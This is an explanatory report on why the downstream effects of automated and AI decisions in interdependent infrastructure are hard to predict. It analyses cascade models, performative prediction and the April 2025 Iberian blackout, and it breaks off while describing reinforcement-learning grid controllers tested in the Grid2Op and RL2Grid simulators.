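# Predicting and overseeing the unintended effects of AI decisions in connected systems

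## What makes the effects of automated decisions hard to predict

An automated decision is one that a machine makes and carries out without a person approving it each time, such as opening a valve, braking a car, setting an interest rate or disconnecting a power line. Some of these decisions come from artificial intelligence (AI), which here means a model that learned its behaviour from data. Many others come from ordinary automation, which follows rules that an engineer wrote. People make similar decisions themselves, often on a model's advice. All these decisions act on systems that depend on other systems. A downstream effect is a change that an operator's decision causes outside the operator's own system, or after the period the operator was watching.

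Predicting the effects of an automated decision requires predicting both what the model will output for a given input and what will happen once that output is acted on. An engineer can often find out what a fixed model will output by running it, but even a perfect prediction of the output leaves its effects unknown. A bank can know exactly what interest rate its model will set for an applicant and still have no idea whether that rate will push the applicant into default.

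The sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, is the classic treatment of the second problem. It traces unanticipated consequences to ignorance, error, a desire for the immediate result so strong that people don't consider other effects, values that require an action regardless of what follows, and public predictions that change the events they describe. The more common term today, "unintended consequence", is broader than Merton's because it covers any effect the decision-maker did not aim at, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. A side effect that an operator foresees and accepts is therefore still an unintended consequence, though the operator can hardly use surprise as an excuse.

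### Coupling, cascades and common causes

Effects spread through coupling, a link through which the state of one system changes the state of another. In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds, and their scheme is still the usual one. Penn State World Campus reprints their examples in its course material. A railway and a coal-fired power station have a physical link, since each needs what the other delivers. A cyber link carries information, as when a grid relies on its computerised control system. A geographic link is closeness, so one fire can cut a power cable and an optical fibre slung under the same bridge even though neither affects the other. Logical links cover everything else, chiefly human choice, as when cheap petrol increases holiday traffic.

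A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure raises the load or stress on what remains. Suppose three power lines, each able to carry 100 units, share a load of 240. Each carries 80, and every reading looks normal. If a tree brings one line down, the load on the other two rises to 120 each and protective relays disconnect both, so losing one line cuts off the entire supply. With four lines, each carries 60, and losing one raises the load on the others to 80, so no more lines fail. Losing a second line raises the load on the remaining two to 120 each, and both disconnect. In general, *n* equal lines of capacity *c* under a load *L* can withstand *k* losses only if *L*/(*n* − *k*) is no greater than *c*, so a load of 240 needs at least three working lines.

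Three lines carrying a load of 200 can just survive the loss of one, but at 201 the loss of one line brings down the other two. Suppose that an AI scheduling program had raised the load from 195 to 240 because each line had room to spare. Its decision would have been predictable, and correct by every measurement it had, but it would have used up the margin that could have contained the effect of the fallen tree. No instrument on any single line would have shown this. The two later trips were ordinary automation, in which a relay compares a current with a setting. A person with a minute to act could have saved the supply by cutting 40 units of demand.

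Larger models of overload work similarly. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which every node can carry its normal load plus a fixed tolerance, and a node that exceeds this limit fails and sends its traffic elsewhere. The three lines above had a tolerance of 25 per cent but needed 50 per cent to stop the failure from spreading. In networks with a few very busy hubs, a random failure seldom spreads, but the failure of the busiest hub can bring down much of the system.

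Common-cause failure looks similar from outside, but the parts fail together because they share a weakness or a trigger, without one failure causing the next. The fire under the bridge is one example, and the driverless taxis that stalled across San Francisco in the power cut of December 2025 are another. Shared causes make backups less reliable than calculations that assume independent failures would suggest. If each of three lines fails independently on one day in a thousand, all three fail together on one day in a billion. If the lines hang on the same towers and a storm fells those towers on one day in ten thousand, the joint failure becomes a hundred thousand times as likely, although each line alone is almost as reliable as before.

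### Small errors in the starting state

In some systems, tiny differences grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz saw this in 1961 when he restarted a weather simulation using 0.506, the rounded value on a printout, instead of the 0.506127 in the computer's memory. The second run soon looked nothing like the first.

A one-line rule shows why more precise instruments improve predictions so little. The rule takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats. It involves no chance, yet an error in the starting number doubles at each step on average. An error of one part in a million grows to fill the whole range after about twenty steps, and measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten steps.

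Many engineered systems are far more predictable than this. A thermostat returns a room to its set temperature from almost any starting point, which is why its designer chose it. But a system that isn't chaotic can still be sensitive to small differences if it is near a threshold. An operator who measures the load on the three lines as 200, to within one per cent, cannot tell whether the next fallen tree will leave the power supply intact or cut it off completely.

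### Too many combinations of failures

Grid planners commonly check that the loss of any single component will not start a cascade. A system of 10,000 components requires 10,000 such checks, which is manageable. But serious accidents tend to involve several failures at once, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of failures. Ten thousand components form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. A computer that simulated a thousand cases a second would finish the pairs in fourteen hours, the triples in a little over five years, and the sets of four in about thirteen thousand years.

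Prediction is even harder because, as Valdez and colleagues point out, the result of an overload cascade depends on the order in which parts fail. Each failure reroutes the load before the next. Three failures can happen in six orders, so 167 billion possible sets of three failures become about a trillion possible sequences. That count also leaves out the many conditions other than failure, such as a sensor that reads five per cent low, which has not failed by most definitions.

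Most combinations are harmless, though, so analysts do not need to check them all. The same review describes simulations of the power grid of the United States and southern Canada in which only a small fraction of lines was vulnerable. How far a cascade spread depended partly on the distance between the first failure and these lines. The tendency of certain components to fail together was also a useful predictor. A search for dangerous combinations can start with the vulnerable lines and the components that tend to fail together, but it cannot guarantee that the combinations it skips are safe.

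### Predictions that change what they predict

Feedback is a different kind of limit on prediction, one that more computing power cannot remove. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome. In the paper's opening example, a model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The result is a form of distribution shift, the machine learning term for a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. In this case, deploying the model causes the shift.

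A toy model from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, can be applied to lending. Suppose that 70 per cent of a high-risk group would default if no forecast influenced the terms of their loans, and that acting on a forecast adds to that rate a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. (In a low-risk group, forecasts below 50 per cent reduce defaults in the same way.) The first model predicts 70 per cent. The bank acts on it, and 75 per cent default. Engineers retrain the model on the new data, it predicts 75 per cent, and 76.25 per cent default. Further rounds settle at about 76.7 per cent, where the forecast matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data the model has brought about returns the same model.

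At the resting point the model looks excellent because the borrowers it marked as risky default at the predicted rate. The data don't show that the bank itself caused nearly seven percentage points of that rate. A model that forecast a 90 per cent default rate would raise the actual rate to 80 per cent, yet its average squared error would be lower (0.170 against 0.179) because a group that defaults more uniformly is easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes learning, which fits the model to the world as it is, from steering, which changes the world to make it easier to predict. An engineer who watches only the error score cannot tell whether learning or steering improved it.

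Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model when the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to the shape of the error function being minimised. Without such a condition, the model can oscillate forever. For example, suppose drivers crowd onto a road whenever a navigation service forecasts that it will probably be clear, and avoid it when the forecast is that it will probably be jammed. If the service retrains each day on the previous day's traffic, it will alternate between predicting a jam and a clear road, and be wrong every day.

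Social scientists debated this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that sound economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would disturb the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that his conclusion was too strong. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, with no sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published. Their proofs gave no practical way to find that forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, provided a practical method that doesn't require continuity, because the forecaster can randomise. It produces forecasts that are calibrated however people react to them, meaning roughly that events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the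 time.

This answers Morgenstern, but only weakly, because Perdomo also shows that such a forecast can pass every calibration test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a service on the contrary road could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to call a jam slightly more or slightly less likely than not. Its forecasts would be right on average over the year but useless to drivers.

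How much a model's predictions affect outcomes depends on what it predicts. A storm forecast doesn't change the storm, but it can change what people in the storm's path do. Where people are involved, outside changes usually affect the data too. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the ordinary case as one in which data drift partly because of the model and partly for reasons beyond anyone's control. When a model starts making errors, its operator sees the combined effect of both.

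### Links missing from the model

Better measurement helps with errors in the starting data, and more computing power helps with the number of possible combinations, but neither reveals a link between systems that nobody has recorded. Peerenboom and Fisher recount in *System and Sector Interdependencies* that a United States presidential commission identified this problem in 1997. The commission noted that dependence between infrastructures lets a minor, routine disturbance grow, and that people may not recognise the dependence until a major failure exposes it.

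*Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* traces how a winter storm in Texas in February 2021 cut natural gas production, which reduced gas-fired generation and then disrupted the wider power system, the water supply and the petrochemical industry, with no single operator responsible. Power cuts also disrupted the gas supply. A joint federal inquiry later that year found that when grid operators ordered rotating power cuts to save the system, some of the cuts fell on gas wells and processing plants, because most of these had never registered as critical customers. The people who gave those orders made sound decisions on the information they had, but they did not know that some of the load they were cutting helped keep their own power stations supplied with fuel.

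Indirect dependencies are the easiest to overlook. In *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, Lewis and Petit separate first-order dependencies, such as a town's need for water, from second-order ones, such as the water pumps' need for a substation. The town's planners know about the water company, but they have no contract with the substation and may not know which substation the pumps use. Lewis and Petit say such links are missed partly because each sector is usually managed and regulated on its own.

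AI links organisations in ways that older maps of connected systems leave out. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, notes that organisations with no pipe or cable between them may use the same model, cloud provider or stream of updates. A fault in the shared part can then cause failures in all of them, and a model of physical connections will not show this. The review's worked example, in which an assistant gives grid operators bad advice after someone has tampered with its source documents, is hypothetical. The shared dependence would be easy to find if someone collected the organisations' procurement lists.

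Predictions can also leave out changes in people's behaviour. When a technology makes an activity cheaper, people tend to do more of it, which reduces or cancels the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*, an assessment for the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) report that studies of AI's environmental footprint long left out such indirect effects and counted mainly electricity, water and hardware. They acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably quantify the omitted effects.

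### Whether accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow classed systems by two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in sequences that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few ways to pause or improvise. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident in which small failures combine faster than anyone can understand them. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design and no amount of care can rule them out, not because they are frequent.

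Each added safety device creates more interactions, because it is itself part of the system. An organisation also cannot easily manage both complexity and tight coupling, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires drilled, centralised responses.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with remarkably few disasters. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues spent years observing air traffic control, a large electricity company and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. La Porte and Paula Consolini set out the argument in a 1991 paper, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. Carrier crews follow the formal hierarchy in quiet periods, but when the pace rises, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and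 even a junior sailor can halt a landing. Crews train constantly, check one another's work, and earn praise for reporting their own mistakes.

The Berkeley group's theory predicts a long safe record, but Perrow's also predicts that most years will be safe, so such a record can't quite settle the dispute between them. Scott Sagan therefore looked for near-misses in a system with a spotless record, the American nuclear arsenal, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many, and sided more with Perrow. In one, a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in 1968 near the American early-warning radar base in Greenland. The Air Force had kept a bomber circling over the radar as a backup means of confirming an attack there, but the crash could itself have been mistaken for the first sign of an attack.

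The Berkeley findings apply only partly to automated decisions, because everything the carrier crews did well happened slowly enough for people to notice, speak and intervene. Where a relay or a trained controller acts in a fraction of a second, the crews' practices still help with design, rehearsal and repair, but there may be no time to defer to the expert during the event itself. Perrow's case is therefore stronger for fast automation than for the organisations over which the two camps originally argued, though nobody has shown that accidents are inevitable.

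### Sudden collapse in networks that depend on each other

Perrow used no equations, but physicists later developed a mathematical model that became the standard reference for the claim that coupling makes systems fragile. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), published in *Nature* in 2010, models two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Links within each network are random. Each power station is paired with exactly one computer, and the two depend on each other. A node fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the largest surviving cluster of its own network.

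When some power stations fail at random, the computers that depend on them fail too. This cuts other computers off from the main cluster, so they also fail and take down their own power stations. Failures pass back and forth between the two networks until they stop or nothing is left working. For random networks, the equations have an exact solution. If each node has four links on average, a single network keeps a large connected cluster until it has lost three quarters of its nodes, and the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as that point approaches. The coupled pair collapses after an initial loss of about 39 per cent, and at that threshold the share of nodes still working together drops abruptly from about 31 per cent to zero.

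In simulations with 128,000 nodes per network, set just past the threshold, some runs kept a working core and others fragmented completely, although all the runs had the same settings and differed only by chance. Near the threshold, the cascade also slows almost to a stop before it finishes. Valdez and colleagues, who include two of the original model's inventors, see this plateau as a chance to stop the collapse with little effort. But an operator who saw the damage level off might just as easily conclude that the worst was over.

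Real grids differ from this picture because a failed line's power reroutes along every parallel path, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away rather than adjacent. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) warned in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* that judging a grid's weakness from the shape of its network alone can mislead. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, then tested the central claim on a model of the Polish grid. The model has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, an average of about 2.42 links per node when each link is counted at both ends. Under the formula of Buldyrev and colleagues, two interdependent random networks need an average of about 2.46 to hold together, so a pair as sparse as the Polish grid could not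 function even with every node intact.

Korkali and colleagues coupled the grid to a communication network, disabled five per cent of the nodes at random, and computed where the power would flow. They tried three designs. In the first, the communication equipment had reliable batteries and never failed from lack of power. In the second, it failed in proportion to the local loss of supply. More coupling made the grid safer in both, because the control centre could detect an overload and cut supply or demand before the line tripped. Coupling did harm only in the third design, where the failure of a communication node immediately shut down the generation and demand beside it. The physicists' model assumes something very similar to the third design, and its communication network has no useful function.

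Valdez and colleagues largely accept the point. They present their models as demonstrations of what can happen, not as precise enough for engineering a particular system, and agree that coupling strengthens a grid whose power stations can run without their control links. They add that control system failures have often played a crucial part in real blackouts, and that data on how real networks depend on one another are scarce. The sudden collapse is therefore possible, and whether a given system is exposed to it depends on what each part does when the part it relies on stops working.

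The more realistic model also has gaps. To keep the calculation manageable, Korkali and colleagues assumed that voltage stays at its normal level throughout the grid. This simplification is common and usually harmless, but it does not hold for the Iberian blackout of April 2025, in which voltage ran out of control.

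## How small decisions led to the Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting power to more than 50 million people. It was Europe's worst blackout in over twenty years and the first on the continent known to result from excess voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, whose grids the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026.

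ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the slides for the panel's press briefing, presents the causes of the blackout as a tree of interacting factors. These factors all stem from people, rules and conventional equipment, and the panel did not identify AI as a cause. Control room staff decided which lines and devices to switch, while relays and plant controllers followed settings that engineers had chosen years before. Most of these decisions were reasonable given what each decision-maker could see, so the case is a useful baseline for later cases in which a learned model makes some of the choices.

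### How a grid controls its voltage

Spain's main transmission network runs at about 400 kilovolts (kV), and the usual European limits are 380 and 420 kV. Operators control the voltage with reactive power, which flows back and forth between the network and connected equipment without doing useful work. Feeding reactive power into the network raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long line produces reactive power whenever it is live, and also absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. Halving the current cuts the absorption to a quarter but barely changes the production, so voltage tends to rise on lightly loaded lines.

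Spain's rules required large conventional power stations to absorb more reactive power when the voltage was high. Most wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Staff at the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, also switched shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) on and off by hand.

### From the oscillations to the first disconnection

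The morning looked ordinary, with Spain exporting about 5 gigawatts. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) describes the panel's findings about what happened next. At 12:03, power and voltage began to swing 0.63 times a second and continued for about five minutes. The panel traced this to power converters in one area of southern Spain. These are the electronics that connect equipment such as solar panels to the grid. A slower swing followed from 12:19 to 12:22, in a long-known pattern in which distant parts of the European grid move against each other.

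Operators in Spain and France responded to the oscillations with measures from an agreed protocol. They cut exports to France, reconnected lines inside Spain and switched a direct-current link between the countries to a constant flow. The oscillations died down, but the lines carried less current and the reconnected ones added reactive power, so the voltage rose. Staff had also switched off some reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

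The measures that damped the oscillations also raised the voltage. This effect was unintended but foreseeable, and ENTSO-E's slides describe it as a natural result of the measures. At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kV, and no reading on the main network required an emergency response.

Large wind and solar plants then reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) in under a minute. This pushed the voltage up because the plants also absorbed less reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate the effect in *The Iberian Blackout*, a study since updated with the panel's findings. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output, so the reduction removed roughly 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption just as the grid needed more.

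Meanwhile, the net demand of local distribution grids rose by about 317 MW. Part of this increase came from rooftop solar systems that shut themselves off because of high voltage. Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could monitor or control most of these systems.

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. The voltage on the main network there was 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit, but overvoltage relays often measure on the plant's side of a transformer, where the voltage can already be too high. The disconnected plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, and without that absorption the voltage rose further for their neighbours. Each disconnection raised the voltage on the remaining plants, just as each failure in the earlier example of three power lines raised the load on the remaining lines.

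### The collapse and the restart

The table follows the times and quantities that ENTSO-E, Power Magazine and the trade publication Digital Substation give from the panel's work.

| Time | Event | What acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; smaller wind and solar units lose another 208 MW | Plant controllers following changed set points; some causes unknown |
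| 12:32:57 | Granada: 355 MW lost | Overvoltage relay |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz: 727 MW lost | Automatic disconnection |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Five provinces: 928 MW lost | Automatic disconnection |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe; both shed demand | Automatic defence plans |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France open | Relays |
| 12:33:24 | Direct-current link to France, still exporting, disconnects | Automatic disconnection |
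| 12:33:29 | Full blackout | |

Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's leaders, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That was 21 seconds after the Granada trip.

The defence plans worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of generation, not for rising voltage. When generation falls short, the frequency drops, and relays disconnect customers to restore the balance. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage, as can a sudden loss of data-centre demand. Some circuits also carry rooftop solar power, so disconnecting them removes generation along with demand.

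Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was everything the two mainland grids were supplying. Operators rebuilt the system using power stations that can start without outside electricity and the connections to France and Morocco. Several local restarts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to re-energise those areas from neighbouring ones. Telephone failures at power stations and local network companies slowed the work. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at about 04:00.

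### Why the N-1 rule did not prevent it

The N-1 rule requires a grid to stay within its limits after losing any one of its *N* components. Control room staff test this by computing the flows and voltages that would follow each possible loss. *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (Power Peak Digest, 2025) reports that Europe's regional coordination centres found no violations when planning for the day of the blackout, and Digital Substation reports that the grid passed all the operators' coordination calculations that morning.

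Such calculations leave out much of what mattered in the blackout. Albustami and Taha explain that the usual check computes where the main network will settle after a component is lost, but not the voltage at relays inside power plants or what happens in the seconds before the network settles. A check on the loss of single components also doesn't cover a rapid fall in output from plants that stay connected.

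The calculations also depended on plants following the rules. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, acknowledged in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that its daily planning always assumed they would. The panel found that several large conventional generators had matched their required reactive output less than 75 per cent of the time. These generators often ran on manufacturers' default settings, and their owners paid no penalty for falling short.

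Speed was another difficulty. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, reports that staff carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Automated security tools typically rerun every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can leave operators acting on results for a grid that has already changed. EPRI could not find out which tools the Spanish control room had. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the generating companies in the dispute over blame, paid for the review.

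Red Eléctrica concluded that the day's events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion", because it counted two oscillations and three separate faulty losses of generation. But the Granada trip removed about one per cent of Spain's generation, which a secure grid should be able to lose. If that trip set off the later ones, the grid had stopped meeting the N-1 criterion before 12:32:57 and the calculations had not shown it. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the later rounds disconnected, so the evidence can't settle whether the Granada trip was the cause.

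### Reconstructing the cascade

The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They also indicated that more inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe's. The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the rise in voltage.

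The order of events is less certain. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that it could not put many events in sequence because they happened so close together and some recorders' clocks did not agree well enough. The panel also warned that its list may omit some disconnections. Owners of several plants that tripped before the blackout said they had no fault recordings, and there were too few high-speed sensors to reconstruct the oscillations fully. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed rooftop solar systems tripping as the voltage rose, but the panel could not investigate that part of the cascade in depth.

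Albustami and Taha focused more on the blackout's mechanism than on its exact sequence. They built a 2,000-node model grid with the same weaknesses as the Iberian grid, including wind and solar plants that ran at a fixed power factor close to their disconnection voltage. A drop in renewable output made part of the model grid collapse. When the same plants adjusted their reactive power in response to the voltage, none disconnected.

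The researchers then screened 74 possible events in the model's state before the drop. Their method took under four minutes on one processor core and flagged the drop and 45 of the other 73 events as dangerous. Full simulation confirmed that 33 of those 45 would disconnect further plants. A tool like this might have given an operator a useful warning, but the researchers knew which mechanism to look for and tested the method on a model grid they had built themselves. The method also needs voltage readings from inside the plants. In tests on smaller grids with readings only from the transmission side, it did not have enough data to judge 98 per cent of the plants.

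### Why nobody had planned for excess voltage

In July 2025 ENTSO-E said that cascading voltage rises had never before been linked to a blackout in Europe (quoted in Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren's study of the event). The panel's spokespeople gave this lack of precedent as the reason generators had no general duty to control voltage.

Thresholds for reporting incidents reflected this experience. The blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) reproduces the panel's classification of the event. Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, but the European scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations before the blackout did not meet any of the scale's criteria either.

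Spain's voltage rules left little room for error. They allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin between the highest permitted voltage and the point where a generator could disconnect was therefore 5 kV for some generators and zero for others. Some plants had relays set to trip below these limits or without the required delay, and at least ten disconnections broke the rules.

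There were warnings before the blackout. EPRI describes repeated breaches of voltage limits in earlier years and frequent disconnections of generators and customers. Red Eléctrica had asked for renewable plants to take part in voltage control and was waiting for regulatory approval, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC. Albustami and Taha judge that nobody could easily have predicted the minute-by-minute path, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible beforehand. That seems right, so the blackout's novelty is a weaker excuse than it first appears.

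### The dispute over responsibility

The panel had no mandate to assign liability, so every party could draw support from its findings. Red Eléctrica blamed conventional generators for failing to control voltage and other plants for disconnecting when they should not have. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) quotes it as saying after the final report that it "did not fail". The large electricity companies blamed Red Eléctrica's planning. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the president of their association says that, despite earlier alerts, Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from conventional spinning machines that help control voltage.

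Renewable plants contributed to the blackout because they ran at a fixed power factor, so voltage rose as their output fell. The solar industry points out, in a statement carried by Strategic Energy, that the law did not then allow these plants to control voltage. Spain changed the rule on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. Opponents of Spain's planned nuclear phase-out blamed renewable energy, but the share of renewables alone does not explain the collapse. Spain had run on a similar share in the days before it, according to NREL, an American government laboratory.

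The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, has not yet decided who should pay. In October 2026 it criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination of the restart and warned that the restoration process had never been fully tested (González, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, 2026). By 3 December it had calculated its first proposed fines, all for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026). The three cases it classes as very serious include those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026). The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026).

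### What the panel recommended

The panel wants generators to respond to voltage wherever possible, and operators to see in real time how much reactive power they have in reserve. It asks Spain to keep to the 420 kV limit and calls for defence plans that can detect a rapid rise in voltage. Small solar systems should stay connected during brief voltage peaks, and power stations that can restart the grid after a blackout should prove it in realistic tests every three years. All this is technically feasible today, but the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel left open whether existing plants should pay for upgrades.

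The panel also recommends switching shunt reactors automatically, because staff could not have reconnected them in time. Speed alone would not be enough, because the relays that disconnected the plants were also automatic, and each protected its own equipment while making the voltage worse for the next plant. The panel therefore asks operators to check that protection settings suit the whole grid, and to investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, before several happen at once.

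## Learning controllers tested in simulated power grids

The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout did not find AI among its causes, but researchers have spent years training AI controllers for power grids. They do almost all of this work in simulation, trying decisions on a computer model of the grid before, or instead of, trying them on the real one. A controller can black out a simulated country thousands of times without harming anyone, and its designers can rerun the same day to see whether a different action would have prevented the blackout.

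### How reinforcement learning works

Most of these controllers learn through reinforcement learning. At each step, the controller receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and selects an action using a rule called the policy. It then receives a numerical reward, and it gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. The designers specify only the reward and don't tell the controller which action was correct, so an effect that the reward leaves out has no influence on what the controller learns.

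An action may help or do damage many steps later, so the program maximises the expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀ is the reward for the present step, *r*₁ is the reward for the next step, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Many methods keep an estimate of the future reward that each state leads to. Suppose a program values its current state at 10, acts, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state it values at 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new estimate for the first state is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so 10 was too high. If the program corrects a tenth of the gap, the value becomes 9.64. After many such corrections, states that tend to come before a collapse end up with low values. A power grid has far too many states to list in a table, so a neural network estimates the values or selects the actions directly.

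The discount factor also limits how much delayed effects count in training. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) settled on 0.9 for *RL2Grid*, a set of standard tests for grid controllers, after trying higher values. Their controllers act every five minutes, so a reward four hours ahead has less than one per cent of the weight of an immediate one (0.9⁴⁸), and damage that appears the next morning has practically none.

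### The Grid2Op simulator

RL2Grid runs on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator built by RTE, the company that operates France's transmission grid. At each five-minute step, the controller receives the output of every generator, the demand at every point, the load on every line as a share of its limit, and any planned maintenance. If it can switch connections, it also receives the current layout of the grid.

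The controller can disconnect or reconnect a line, or rearrange the connections inside a substation. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and customers attach. When everything is attached to the same busbar, the substation works as a single junction. Moving some attachments to the other busbar splits it into two junctions, which changes the routes power takes through the network. Rearranging connections costs almost nothing, but the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of attachments. One substation with seven attachments has 55 possible arrangements, and some substations in the larger grids have more than 65,000.

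The controller can also change the planned output of generators (redispatch) or cut back wind and solar power. Both cost money because someone has to compensate the owners or buy replacement power. Some test grids also have batteries.

Grid2Op disconnects a line that stays overloaded for too long (more than two steps in RL2Grid). The line's power then moves to the remaining lines, which can lead to a cascade. An episode ends early if the grid fails to meet demand or breaks into separate parts. Otherwise it lasts a month, or about 8,000 steps in RL2Grid.

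The simulator controls voltage and balances generation with demand automatically, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in their survey, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. RL2Grid also leaves voltage and reactive power out of the data its controllers receive. A controller trained this way never practises controlling voltage, the problem that blacked out Spain and Portugal. Its time steps are also too long for such an event, since the collapse took 32 seconds from the Granada trip to the full blackout and could have begun and ended between two of the controller's decisions.

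Marchesini and colleagues list other gaps. The data are realistic but synthetic, and the largest test grid has 118 substations, while real operators may manage thousands of connection points. The simulator does not fully capture real substations' limits on which equipment can connect to which busbar. It also removes lines at random, whereas the N-1 rule requires testing the loss of each one.

### Contests that came before RL2Grid

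RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) contests in 2019. The first used a grid of 14 substations and allowed only switching. By the end of 2020 the largest grid had 118 substations, and an automated opponent attacked lines in one of the contests. The 2021 contest rewarded controllers for warning a human operator in time when the controllers were about to fail.

Learned controllers won most of the contests, but simpler methods often came close. In 2022, the runners-up searched through a fixed list of switching actions after failing to do better with reinforcement learning, and the third-placed entry used no learning. All but one of the contest entries that van der Sar and colleagues review tried out actions in the simulator before choosing between them. The exception was an entry from 2019.

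Entrants used different data and different lists of permitted actions, which made their results hard to compare. Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff from the French, British and German grid operators, designed RL2Grid to fix this.

### Survival rates in RL2Grid

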